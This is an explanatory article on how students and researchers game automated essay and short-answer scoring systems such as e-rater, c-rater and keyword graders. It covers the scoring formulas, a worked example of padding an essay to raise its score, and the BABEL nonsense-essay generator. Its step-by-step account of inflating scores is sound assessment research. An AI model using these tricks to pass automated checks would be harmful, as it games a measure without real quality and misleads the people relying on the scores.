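# Keyword stuffing and other gaming of automated essay and short-answer scoring

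## How computers came to score essays and short answers

A 12-year-old boy and his parent found that he could get full marks on short-answer questions in Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, by writing two full sentences and adding a list of keywords, according to Privacy International's *Students game grading algorithm for perfect scores*, which summarises a story in The Verge. Gaming a test means raising the score without improving the ability or knowledge the test is meant to measure. Testing researchers call that ability or knowledge the construct (skill in argument, say, or an understanding of photosynthesis), and they call tricks like the boy's "construct-irrelevant response strategies". His list is an example of keyword stuffing, which means putting the expected words into an answer without saying anything correct with them.

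Computers have scored student writing since the 1960s, mainly because human scoring is slow and expensive. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, the American test for graduate admission, and each wrote two essays, for a total of over 1.3 million. These figures come from *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), written for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test. The programs that took over part of this work measured features that tend to accompany good writing or correct content, and a student can supply many of those features without the quality that usually comes with them.

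### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, started the first serious attempt to score essays by computer, Project Essay Grade (PEG), in December 1964. He coined two words to distinguish what a teacher cares about from what a machine can count. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge. A "prox", which would now be called a proxy, is a variable that the computer measures as an approximation to a trin. Page's 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* gives "aptness of word choice", or diction, as an example of a trin. His prox for diction was the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by looking up each word in a stored list of common ones.

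For the first trial, Page collected 272 essays from pupils in grades 8 to 12 of one American high school and had at least four teachers judge the overall quality of each. Typists punched the essays onto cards, and the program measured thirty proxes in each essay. Some were obvious, such as spelling errors, and others less so, such as dashes, apostrophes, and whether the essay had a title. Multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best predicts a target, then turned the thirty measurements into a predicted mark.

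The predicted marks correlated with the teachers' marks at .71, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. Of the individual proxes, variation in word length had the highest correlation with the teachers' marks (.53), followed by average word length (.51). The correlation was .34 for commas and .32 for essay length. Essays with more common words tended to get lower marks (−.48). Average sentence length had almost no correlation with the marks (.04).

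Page then applied the weights from 138 essays to 138 others by different students. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, and asked readers in the heading which judge was the computer. All ten correlations fell between .44 and .61, and readers could not have identified the computer from them.

Page knew the objection that a machine might judge mechanics but never originality. So in 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five separate traits, with eight teachers to an essay, and tested how well the same thirty proxes predicted the marks for each trait. The predictions correlated with the marks for creativity at .71, about as well as for style (.73) and slightly better than for mechanics (.69). Page took this as a point in the machine's favour. It can also be read as a warning, because the proxes predicted the creativity marks this well even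 though none of them measures creativity in any sense that a teacher would accept.

Page openly described his method as the simulation of human ratings, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced", and distinguished it from a deeper analysis that would measure the trins (the intrinsic qualities of the writing) themselves. He said essay grading had overtaken machine translation, which was then making little progress, because a translator must account for every nuance of the input, whereas a grader needs only a portion of it. His programs largely ignored word order, which suggests that a pupil who scrambled the words inside each sentence would have lost few marks.

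The method was still in use in the 1990s. Education Week (1995) reported that Page and ETS ran a blind test on 1,314 essays from a teacher licensing exam and used 1,014 of them to tune the program.

### Writing quality and correct content

Page also distinguished style from content, and the field is still divided that way. Essay scoring measures how well someone writes. Short-answer scoring checks whether a brief answer is correct, so a clumsy sentence with the right fact in it should get the mark. Students are therefore tempted to pad essays with extra length and grander words, and to put the expected terms in short answers.

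In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identifies the three major essay-scoring products since 1990 as Vantage's IntelliMetric, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor and ETS's e-rater. Perelman is the most persistent critic of these systems, and later built the nonsense-essay generator BABEL with three students. ETS has used e-rater since 1999, according to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006). Like PEG, from which it directly descends, e-rater scores an essay as a weighted sum of measurable features, but it adds language-processing software that can detect grammatical errors.

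The Intelligent Essay Assessor instead compares a new essay with essays of known quality. It uses latent semantic analysis, a technique that infers how words are related in meaning from the contexts in which they occur. Blood notes in *Automated Essay Scoring*, a literature review, that the system evaluates content and does not use word order. Short-answer scoring also evaluates content, so the line between it and essay scoring is not perfectly sharp.

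Short-answer graders vary in sophistication, and some are very crude. Edgenuity's published rule, quoted by The Independent, gave 100 per cent to an answer with at least one of the keywords and zero to an answer with none. ETS's c-rater looked for the concepts in a model answer, however the student phrased them. Other systems train a classifier on answers that people have already marked.

A machine can have an advantage over a human rater when answers are scored for facts. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes a hypothetical question that gives students a table of facts about wind, solar and other energy sources and asks them to defend one. A machine that looks only for the facts will not overlook missing ones, as a human rater might when an answer is funny or passionate.

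### From human marks to a scoring formula

A developer of a feature-based essay scorer still follows roughly the steps that Page did. People mark a sample of essays on one question. A program measures a set of features x₁, x₂, … in each essay, and regression picks the weights b₀, b₁, b₂, … so that

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

comes as close as possible to the human marks. The developer then runs the formula on essays that played no part in the fitting and compares its scores with the human ones.

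A person who marks with a rubric (a written description of what each score requires) is supposed to compare the answer with the rubric. The fitted formula usually doesn't make that comparison. According to the Center for Assessment, the machine uses human scores to determine which features count and how much. A formula that fits one question often works poorly on another, so in practice each test question needs its own research.

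Because human marks are the target, agreement with human marks became the test of success. The simplest measure is the share of essays on which two scorers give the same mark, but it treats a near miss and a wild miss alike, and some agreement would occur by luck. The field's usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which deals with both problems:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

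The chance figure comes from pairing every score of one scorer with every score of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a teacher gives four essays the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The only error is one point on the last essay, so the average squared difference is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Pairing every teacher mark with every machine mark makes sixteen pairs, whose average squared difference is 2. This is the difference expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.875. If the machine instead gives the last essay a 1, it still matches the teacher on three of the four essays, but the average squared difference is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, the difference expected by chance is 2.5, and kappa drops to 0.10. Testing programmes commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scorer.

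### The 2012 vendor comparison

The best-known use of this measure came in April 2012, when Mark Shermis of the University of Akron presented a study he had written with Ben Hamner. The Hewlett Foundation had paid for a competition in which nine vendors trained their engines on student writing from six American states. The eight sets of essays contained 22,029 papers in total, and the vendors received 60 per cent of them with human scores attached. Shermis and Hamner concluded in their abstract that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. The university went further in its press release, claiming "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

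The table gives the quadratic weighted kappas from that study, which Perelman (2024) reproduces in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*. Set 2 has two rows because readers scored it twice, once for ideas and style (2A) and once for grammar and spelling (2B). The "reference score" is the official mark the machines had to match.

| Essay set | Reference score | Two human readers, against each other | Nine machines, against the reference: median (range) |
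|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of two readers | .73 | .78 (.66–.82) |
| 2A | first reader only | .80 | .70 (.62–.74) |
| 2B | first reader only | .76 | .66 (.55–.69) |
| 3 | higher of two readers | .77 | .72 (.65–.75) |
| 4 | higher of two readers | .85 | .76 (.67–.81) |
| 5 | higher of two readers | .74 | .81 (.64–.82) |
| 6 | higher of two readers | .74 | .76 (.65–.81) |
| 7 | sum of two readers | .72 | .77 (.58–.84) |
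| 8 | combined, sometimes with a third reader | .61 | .68 (.60–.73) |

The median machine beats the human pair in five rows of nine, which looks like parity. Perelman's main complaint is that the last two columns measure different things. The study compared each human with another human, but each machine with the reference score, and in sets 3 to 6 the reference was the higher of the two human marks. (The published scoring rules say so only for sets 5 and 6; Perelman inferred it for 3 and 4 from the training data.)

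The reference score is the higher of the two readers' marks. If an essay's real quality is 3.4, two competent readers might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and the reference is 4 in three of those four cases. A machine can learn from its training data to round up, but human readers cannot, because they don't know that the higher mark will be used. In set 5, the two readers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the reference averaged 2.51, and the machines averaged between 2.44 and 2.54.

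Perelman's criticism seems right, and the problem may go further than he takes it. He treats sets 1, 7 and 8 as fair because the reference score has the same average as the human marks. But a total of two readers' marks contains less random error than one reader's mark, so it is easier to agree with. That leaves set 2, where the machines and the second human reader were all measured against the same reference. On ideas and style, the human's agreement with it was .80 and that of the best of the nine machines was .74, though this is only one set, with one question.

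Perelman also objects to the essays themselves. Five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words, about the length of a paragraph. The study did not define writing ability, and readers marked sets 3 to 6 for content alone. One of these questions asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed obstacles such as flammable gases, violent air currents and laws banning airships from the area. Perelman was fairly confident that he could score those answers well just by counting key words and synonyms, despite having taken only one programming class, in 1967. If so, a program could agree closely with human readers on that set and still give high marks to any list of the right phrases.

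Other objections concern the statistics. Of the 81 machine kappas, 28 fell below the 0.70 minimum, compared with one of the nine human kappas. Shermis reported no significance tests, and later told a journalist that the vendors had made this a condition of taking part. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a critique from the Australian debate over machine marking of national school tests, adds that Bennett and Zhang also rejected the claim of parity in 2016. This is a notable concession because Bennett holds a research chair at ETS, which sells a scoring engine.

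The engines still have some value. On most of the sets they ranked ordinary student writing roughly as people did, and Perelman himself calls the evidence that people score better inconclusive.

### Human raters as the standard

Automated scoring takes human marks as its standard, but human raters have familiar faults. Zhang notes that some are consistently harsh or lenient, some avoid the ends of the scale, and many change their standards over a long session. Zhang also lists the halo effect, in which one striking quality of an essay affects how a rater judges the rest. This may be part of the reason Page's thirty counts predicted creativity so well. If teachers gave high creativity marks to essays that simply looked fluent, those marks would have been easier to predict. Education Week noted that raters also tend to give longer essays higher marks. A machine trained on such marks can learn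 the raters' biases along with their skill.

Training only partly removes differences between human raters. Blood describes a 2002 study by Kondo-Brown of three trained raters of Japanese writing, all native speakers teaching at the same university. Their scores correlated highly, but each rater was harsher or milder on particular aspects of the writing, especially with very strong and very weak candidates. In 2001, Shi compared native and non-native English speakers marking essays at a Chinese university. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, even though the native speakers tended to look at content and language and the non-native speakers at organisation and length.

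In *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), the National Council of Teachers of English argued that machines match human raters because testing companies train the raters to score like machines, for instance by telling them to ignore whether a claim is accurate.

### Good-faith essays and the rest

The larger weakness of validation by agreement is that nearly all the essays in these studies were written by students trying to answer the question. Among such students, those who can build an argument also tend to use longer words and more commas and to write more, so a program can predict that ability from those features. The regression weights describe only this association and are not evidence that adding commas improves an essay. A student who knows what the formula counts can raise the count without arguing any better, and the association that justified the formula no longer holds for that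 student's essay.

If a sample contains no nonsense, a scorer that gives nonsense top marks can have exactly the same kappa as one that rejects it. Even a few nonsense essays change kappa little. Suppose 500 essays are marked from 1 to 6, with a typical spread of about one point and a kappa of 0.75. If one of them is replaced with a worthless essay that the machine marks 6 and the human marks 1, kappa falls to about 0.73, still well within what any testing programme would accept.

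*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports an early ETS experiment that looked for e-rater's failures. One entry was a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Zhang recalls that e-rater gave it the highest score and human raters gave it the lowest possible. ETS has since fixed that flaw, but Zhang still thought that sophisticated words and long memorised passages might raise a score, and conceded that they can sway human raters too. In 2013 she advised against using a machine as the only scorer in high-stakes tests. At that time ETS combined e-rater's score with human ratings in the TOEFL, its test of English for foreign students, but used it in the GRE only to check the human score.

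## What the scoring formulas reward

Most companies that sell essay scorers keep their formulas secret. ETS is a partial exception. When it rebuilt e-rater in the mid-2000s, Attali and Burstein described all ten features of the new version (V.2), how the program computes each one, and how much each contributes to the score. Readers can therefore work out from their paper alone which tricks ought to raise a mark. The basic design has lasted, and Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) still describe essay scorers as weighted combinations of linguistic features.

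### The ten features of e-rater V.2

Four of the features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program detects many grammatical errors statistically. From a large body of edited text it has counts of how often pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech occur, and it flags pairs in a student's essay that occur much less often than those counts would suggest. The style checks pick up passive sentences, very long or very short sentences, and words that the writer repeats too much. For each category the feature is

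log((errors + 1) ÷ words in the essay)

Attali and Burstein added the 1 to handle essays that have no errors of a given type. They point out that length still matters for these essays. A 400-word essay with no errors gets a lower, and therefore better, error value than a 100-word one.

Two features describe structure. "Organization" compares the essay with a template of eight elements, if the introduction counts as one: an introduction, three body paragraphs, each with a main point and a supporting idea, and a conclusion. A program trained on human-annotated essays labels each stretch of text as one of these elements, and the feature measures how far the essay falls short of the template. Adding a fourth main point does not improve this measure. "Development" depends on the average length of the elements.

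Two more features concern words in general. "Vocabulary" averages an index of how common each word is in English, with rarer words counting as better. "Word length" is the average number of letters per word.

The last two features compare the essay's words with those in essays that people have already marked on the same question. The program gives each word i in the essay a weight:

weight of i = (count of i ÷ count of the essay's most frequent word) × log(N ÷ Nᵢ)

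N is the number of marked essays and Nᵢ is the number that contain the word. It also calculates weights for the pooled essays at each score from 1 to 6, then takes the cosine between the essay's list of weights and each of the six pooled lists. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The two features are the score level with the highest cosine ("max. cos.") and the cosine with the top level ("cos. w/6").

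Because of the logarithm, a word that appears in every marked essay gets a weight of log 1, which is 0, so a student gains nothing on these two features by repeating the obvious word from the question. Words help when the best essays contain them and most others don't. Perelman's example is "entrepreneurship", which many top essays on some question might share. A student can learn to include the word without being able to use it properly.

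### The published weights

The features are in different units, so the program first standardises them: it subtracts the average value for that feature and divides by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. A standardised value of 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation better than average. The score is then a linear formula of the kind that Page used:

score = m + s × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

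The z's are the standardised features and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The constants m and s give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a single human rater's.

Attali and Burstein estimated the weights by regression on more than 25,000 essays, separately for ten groups: school grades 6 to 12, two types of question from the GMAT (the business-school admission test), and the TOEFL. In the seventh-grade formula, organization had 33 per cent of the weight, development 20 per cent and grammar 2 per cent, while similarity to the best essays had none. Usage, mechanics, style, vocabulary, word length and max. cos. had 4 to 9 per cent each, about 45 per cent together. The other groups were broadly similar. Averaged over all ten, organization and development together had more than 40 per cent of the weight, and the two features that depend on the topic had 15 per cent.

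Topic mattered so little that Attali and Burstein could leave it out of the formula. A version with only the other eight features, and one set of weights for all the questions in a programme, agreed with human raters about as well as formulas fitted to each question separately. This meant ETS no longer had to collect and mark hundreds of essays for every new question. It also meant that a student who wanted to game the test could prepare one approach before seeing the question and use it whatever the question was.

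### How length gets into the score

A formula with large positive weights on both organization and development gives higher scores to longer essays, because the number of elements in an essay multiplied by their average length is roughly its word count. Attali and Burstein say they took great care to make the features relatively independent of essay length, and perhaps each one is when taken alone. Perelman cites a 2008 study by Attali and Powers, both of ETS, in which organization and development together tracked the word count so closely that the researchers could use the word count instead. Error rates also fall as an essay gets longer, provided the extra text is clean. In the seventh-grade formula, the six features that length can improve have about three-quarters of the weight.

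The formula learned to reward length from human ratings. Attali and Burstein mention the common finding that a program that considers only length agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

How strongly length predicts human scores seems to depend on the time allowed. Perelman combined figures from several College Board reports, a 2010 study by Milo Beckman and his own writing tests at MIT:

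| Time to write | Share of the variation in scores that length predicts |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

The top row corresponds to a correlation between .63 and .77. Perelman also cites a study of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, where the share was only 1.7 per cent. He argues that students who must write at once about something they have never considered differ in little except how much they write.

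This is plausible, but the figures come from different tests and different students. Assignments with longer deadlines also usually set a word limit, which makes the essays similar in length and would lower the correlation even if time had no effect. Whatever the cause, the 25-minute row is the relevant one for gaming, because large testing programmes mostly set short essays on unfamiliar general topics. The SAT, for example, had just introduced a 25-minute essay when V.2 appeared.

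### A worked example

A hypothetical seventh-grade essay of 200 words is average in every respect. It contains five of the eight elements in the template, at 40 words each. All its standardised values are 0, so the formula gives it the average human mark for that grade, 3.22 out of 6.

The writer now adds the three missing elements and uses error-free stock sentences to bring all eight to 60 words each, making the essay 480 words long. The writer also swaps plain words for long, rare ones, such as "plethora" for "many". None of these changes improves the argument.

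The table uses the published weights for organization, development, grammar and cos. w/6. It divides the 45 per cent shared by the other six features equally, giving each 7.5 per cent. The changes in the standardised values and the multiplier s, set at 2, are invented for illustration. The multiplier has to be larger than the standard deviation of the human marks, about 1.25, because an average of ten features varies less than a single feature.

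| Feature | Weight | Change in standardised value (illustrative) | Points added (weight × change × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | .33 | +1.5 | +0.99 |
| Development | .20 | +0.8 | +0.32 |
| Grammar | .02 | +1.0 | +0.04 |
| Usage | .075 | +1.0 | +0.15 |
| Mechanics | .075 | +1.0 | +0.15 |
| Style | .075 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | .075 | +2.0 | +0.30 |
| Word length | .075 | +2.0 | +0.30 |
| Max. cos. | .075 | −1.0 | −0.15 |
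| Cos. w/6 | .00 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.10** |

The score rises from 3.22 to 5.32, or from a 3 to a 5 after rounding. The extra length accounts for 1.65 of the 2.10 points. The rare words add 0.60 points but also take away 0.15, because they make the essay's vocabulary less like that of good essays on the topic. If vocabulary and word length each had the lowest weight in the published range (4 per cent), the rare words would add 0.32 points instead of 0.60, and at the highest (9 per cent) they would add 0.72. This suggests that a student with limited time should lengthen the essay before adding rare words.

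The order of the rows is more reliable than the total, because a different multiplier would change every row in proportion. Real padding might also be repetitive enough to lower the value of the style feature.

### Values that no genuine essay has

In the sample, essays with slightly longer words get slightly better marks, and the straight line fitted by regression describes this well enough. But the formula applies the same line to essays outside the sample's range. Suppose words average 4.5 letters with a standard deviation of 0.5 (illustrative figures again), and someone submits a text whose words average 12 letters. Its standardised value is +15, which adds 15 × .075 × 2 = 2.25 points from a minor feature. A human reader would find the text unbearable. Nobody in the sample wrote like that, so the regression was fitted without any data showing that the relationship breaks down.

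Development has no upper limit either, though its growth probably slows. The average value that Attali and Burstein report for it is between 3 and 4, which is too low to plausibly be a word count and looks like a logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the average element's length adds the same amount, about 0.55 points under the assumptions used here. That gain takes a lot of work for someone typing new sentences, but little for someone pasting existing ones. Organization does have an upper limit, which an essay reaches when it contains every element of the template.

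A formula could penalise excess by using a negative weight or a curve that bends down. Attali and Burstein instead recommend limiting the weights so that regression does not assign a negative weight where people expect a positive one, because a formula with odd signs is hard to explain to users. The limits are sensible for that purpose, but they also guarantee that a higher value on any feature never lowers the score.

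Besides the scoring formula, e-rater has separate programs that flag anomalous and bad-faith essays, which then get no machine score. Anyone trying to game the formula would also have to get past these programs, and the 2006 paper does not describe how they work.

### Three designs for short answers

Short-answer scoring programs award points for correct content, so length and fancy vocabulary should matter less than in essay scoring. Students can still game these programs because the software has to infer from the words in an answer whether the student has expressed a particular idea.

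Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009), in *c-rater*, give a biology question that is useful for comparing designs. It asks students to identify two common ways in which the body maintains homeostasis (stable internal conditions) during exercise. The rubric accepts three ideas: sweating, dilation of blood vessels, and an increased circulation rate. One idea earns one point and two or more earn two. Consider these two answers, both invented:

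- a correct sentence: "The body starts sweating, and the rate of blood flow rises."
- a list of keywords: "sweating blood vessels circulation"

The crudest design checks answers for keywords. Suppose the teacher enters "sweating", "dilation" and "circulation". Under an all-or-nothing rule like Edgenuity's, where one keyword earns full marks, the list of terms and the correct sentence both get 2 points. Under a proportional rule, with one point for each keyword up to two, the list gets 2 and the sentence gets 1, because "blood flow" is not among the keywords. The teacher can fix this by adding "blood flow", but each synonym added to be fair to honest students also gives keyword stuffers another term that might score.

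The best-documented example of the second design, concept matching, is ETS's c-rater. Leacock and Chodorow (2003), in *C-rater*, reported that it agreed with human graders about 84 per cent of the time. Its patent application, Leacock, Chodorow and colleagues (2003), in *System for rating constructed responses based on concepts and a model answer*, sets out the steps:

1. Clean up the text and split a sentence at words such as "and" if it contains more than one idea.
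2. Label each word's part of speech and group the words into phrases.
3. Extract from each sentence the verb and the things it relates, such as its subject and object.
4. Replace pronouns with the nouns they refer to.
5. Reduce words to their root forms.
6. Match synonyms and similar words to the words in the model answer.
7. Count the matches with the model answer and compare the total with a threshold.

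By 2009, c-rater was estimating the probability of a match and crediting an idea if that probability was at least 0.5. ETS trained the matching step on 1,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as matching or not. Sukkarieh and Blackmore illustrate the effect of the grammatical analysis with the model sentence "Peter threw the ball." A student writes, with misspellings, that Peter was thrown by the ball. The answer contains all the required words, so a keyword list would have accepted it. But Peter and the ball have swapped roles, so c-rater estimates the probability at 0.37 and gives no credit.

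On the biology question, c-rater should give the correct sentence 2 points. The model sentences include "sweating" and "rate of blood flow increases", and "rise" is an accepted substitute for "increase". The list of keywords should get 1 point, for "sweating", because "blood vessels" doesn't mention dilation and "circulation" doesn't mention an increase.

A few more words would give the list full marks, because the model sentences for this question are also mostly bare phrases. But a student who writes "sweating, dilation of blood vessels" has answered the question by naming the two things it asked for. Keyword stuffing differs from answering only when a question asks how things are related, such as what causes what or which of two quantities is larger. Concept matching offers the most protection on those questions, because the model sentence contains a verb with a subject and an object,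 which a string of nouns lacks.

The third design is a trained classifier. In *Auto marking 2*, researchers at Oxford University and the exam board UCLES tried a simple text classifier alongside a method closer to c-rater's on biology answers from the GCSE, the English school exam. A common type of classifier breaks each answer into short sequences of characters and words. The character sequence "sweat" matches "sweat", "sweating" and "sweated", and the word sequence "blood flow" matches that phrase. Training gives each sequence a weight based on how often it appears in answers with high or low marks, and the grader adds up the weights for a new answer.

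Suppose training has produced these illustrative weights: "sweat" 0.9, "circulat" 0.7, "blood flow" 0.4, "blood" 0.3, "vessel" 0.3 and "rate" 0.2. The correct sentence scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8. The list scores higher, at 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2, though both round to 2 points. Honest students rarely hand in bare lists, so the classifier is unlikely to learn from the training data to mark an answer down for having no verb.

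| Design | Correct sentence | List of keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, any match earns full marks | 2 | 2 |
| Keyword list, one point per match | 1 | 2 |
| Concept matching, as in c-rater | 2 | 1 |
| Sequence classifier, illustrative weights | 2 | 2 |

Only concept matching ranks the two answers correctly, and it took the most work. For the 2009 version of c-rater, a person still had to write the model sentences for each question, choose the required words and pick the acceptable synonyms, although ETS had begun to automate this. Sukkarieh and Blackmore tested c-rater on ordinary answers from pupils in Maine to twelve reading and mathematics questions. On eleven of them, it agreed with the human raters less well than the raters agreed with each other.

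### What the designs leave unchecked

No feature in e-rater V.2 depends on whether a statement is true. An essay that dates the French Revolution to 1950 scores the same as one with the right date. The short-answer designs check content, but only by searching for the expected ideas, and they generally ignore whatever else the student says. For each idea, c-rater compares every sentence of the answer with every model sentence and keeps the highest probability. A student who can't remember whether the body sweats or shivers during exercise can write both. Sukkarieh and Blackmore acknowledge that c-rater will struggle to detect wrong statements unless test developers or raters have pointed them out in advance.

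Word order does not affect a keyword-list score, and it affects a sequence classifier's score only among neighbouring words. In c-rater, word order matters within a sentence because it helps determine grammatical roles, but the order of the sentences doesn't matter because the program matches each one separately. E-rater checks word pairs, so it would probably flag grammatical errors if the words in each sentence were scrambled, which is an improvement on Page's program. But nonsense made of ordinary word pairs in ordinary grammatical patterns would pass the same check.

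A keyword list ignores negation, so "the body does not start sweating" still matches. A classifier can learn that "not" before "sweat" is a bad sign, but only if enough students in the training data made that mistake. c-rater has an explicit rule that a negated statement does not match a positive one, but it must first recognise the negation. Sukkarieh and Blackmore say that it misses negation implicit in a word such as "prevented", so "the body stops sweating" might earn the point. The synonym step could also confuse opposites such as "increase" and "decrease", because the method in the 2003 patent application measures how similar two words are by the contexts they appear in, and opposites appear in similar contexts.

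Coherence gets the least attention. In e-rater, the organization feature depends on whether the essay has what looks like a main point followed by what looks like support. As Attali and Burstein describe them, neither this feature nor the development feature tests whether the support is relevant to the point. Short-answer graders have less need of such a test, since a good answer may be a single sentence. But c-rater's developers found that, because it learned from pairs of sentences, it favours long, badly written sentences over short, separate ones. A student who knew this would put every expected phrase into one sentence.

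## Nonsense essays written to fool essay scorers

Readers of e-rater's published formula can guess which tricks should fool it, but those guesses need testing on real submissions. ETS was the first to test them, using trick essays that volunteers wrote by hand. Perelman and his students later built a program that could generate thousands of such essays, and ETS then used it to study its own scorer.

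### The ETS challenge of 2001

An older version of e-rater than V.2 scored the volunteers' essays. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, explain that it could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay. For each question, a regression selected the 8 to 12 features that best predicted human marks. Some features counted elements of sentence structure, such as subordinate clauses or verbs like "would" and "might". Others relied on cue words, such as "in conclusion" to signal a summary or "presumably" to signal an opinion. Like V.2, the program compared the essay's vocabulary with that of marked essays, but it also made this comparison separately for each argument.

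The researchers gave the volunteers a description of the program, including the cue words, and invited them to trick it. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes ETS's summary of the study. The study used four GRE questions of two kinds. An "issue" question states an opinion and asks for the writer's own view, with reasons. An "argument" question presents a short argument and asks how sound its logic is, so simply agreeing with the argument doesn't answer the question.

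Twenty-seven volunteers, including undergraduates, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, received two questions each. For each question, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. They submitted 63 of a possible 108 essays. E-rater and two trained readers scored each essay. The readers knew the general aim of the study but not what the writer had intended.

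The two readers scored within one point of each other on 92 per cent of the trick essays, compared with 99 per cent in a separate study of ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. E-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary essays. Its scores correlated at .42 with one reader's and .37 with the other's, while the two readers' scores correlated at .82. Even the 65 per cent figure overstates e-rater's accuracy, because unrelated scores often fall within a point of each other. Powers and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 44 per cent on another ETS writing test.

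For 54 of the essays, the writers predicted whether e-rater's score would be higher or lower than the readers' average. The table shows how often they were right.

| Writer's prediction | Essays | Gap in predicted direction | Gap of 1 point or more | Gap of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater will score too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| E-rater will score too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

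ETS reports the middle column as success rates of 87 and 42 per cent. The next column, which leaves out half-point gaps between e-rater's score and the readers' average, is a fairer test. Those gaps mean little because e-rater gives only whole-number scores, while the readers' average ends in .5 whenever their marks differ by one point. The two readers gave different marks to about half of the essays. By the fairer test, the writers succeeded with two-thirds of the essays meant to score too high and a quarter of those meant to score too low.

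Getting an essay overscored was probably easier than getting one underscored, because the writer only has to include the features the program measures. An underscored essay has to be good but lack the features that usually come with good writing, many of which skilled writers produce without trying. NCTE notes that the underscored essays had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions, which a program that depends on cue words would miss.

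The two tricks that produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' scores both used repetition. One, which Zhang recalled, was to paste in the same paragraphs over and over. The other was to repeat one paragraph with the first sentence reworded, a few key words replaced and the remaining sentences reordered. Other writers got inflated scores for essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic, as long as the essays contained the relevant content words and complex sentences. E-rater gave a 6 to some essays that merely agreed with an argument question and reused its phrases, while the readers gave them very low marks.

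The study was small and had no control group of essays that were simply bad, which would have shown how much the tricks raised scores. E-rater's scores at the time bunched around the middle of the scale, so a very bad essay would probably have scored somewhat too high even without a trick. But the bunching can't explain why a repeated paragraph scored a 6.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS then added flags for repetition and, according to its summary, sends flagged essays directly to human raters. These changes addressed the two most successful tricks, but not essays that rambled in the right vocabulary.

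### How BABEL writes an essay

Perelman was also writing trick essays by hand. One from 2012 blamed the cost of college on greedy teaching assistants, and e-rater gave it good marks, according to *Erater robotic essay grader effectiveness*, The Verge Today's repost of an article from The Verge. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman recalls that supporters of automated scoring had a "mantra" that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. So he decided to try fooling them with another computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student.

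In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes how he, two MIT undergraduates and one Harvard undergraduate built the BABEL Generator in four weeks, meeting once a week. BABEL stands for Basic Automatic BS Essay Language. The team based the design largely on the proxies that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater V.2.

The user types in one to three keywords. Nobody has published a full account of what happens next, but BABEL builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar. A grammar in this sense is a set of sentence frames with empty slots, plus lists of words that can fill each slot. Published samples suggest roughly these steps for the keywords "snow" and "holidays":

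1. Collect words related to the keywords, such as "vacation" and "snowfall".
2. Pick a frame at random, for example: Why is (keyword) so (adjective) to (noun)?
3. Fill the remaining slots from lists of mostly long, rare words.
4. Pick another frame, add a transition where one is needed, and continue until the essay has about 500 words.

One Babel-generated sentence reads "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The same sentence pattern appears, with different words, in an essay about careers. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, show that rare words are only part of what makes the sentence meaningless, since it still makes no sense when "boisterous to gluttony" is replaced with "rowdy to greed".

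This method supplies most of what the formula counts. The frames provide varied sentence structures and transition phrases, the slots provide rare words, and the program can produce as many paragraphs as needed. BABEL is less reliable on grammar. It drops articles and sometimes gets agreement wrong, and one of its top-scoring essays contains the word "enlightenmented". Perelman points out that automatic checkers miss many such errors, citing research in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, found about 40 per cent of article errors and about 25 per cent of preposition errors.

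The group tried BABEL on the four engines it could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric called My Access, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. All four gave high scores, and according to Perelman the first attempt succeeded. Education Week (2014) reported that one essay scored 5.4 out of 6, placing it in the 90th percentile.

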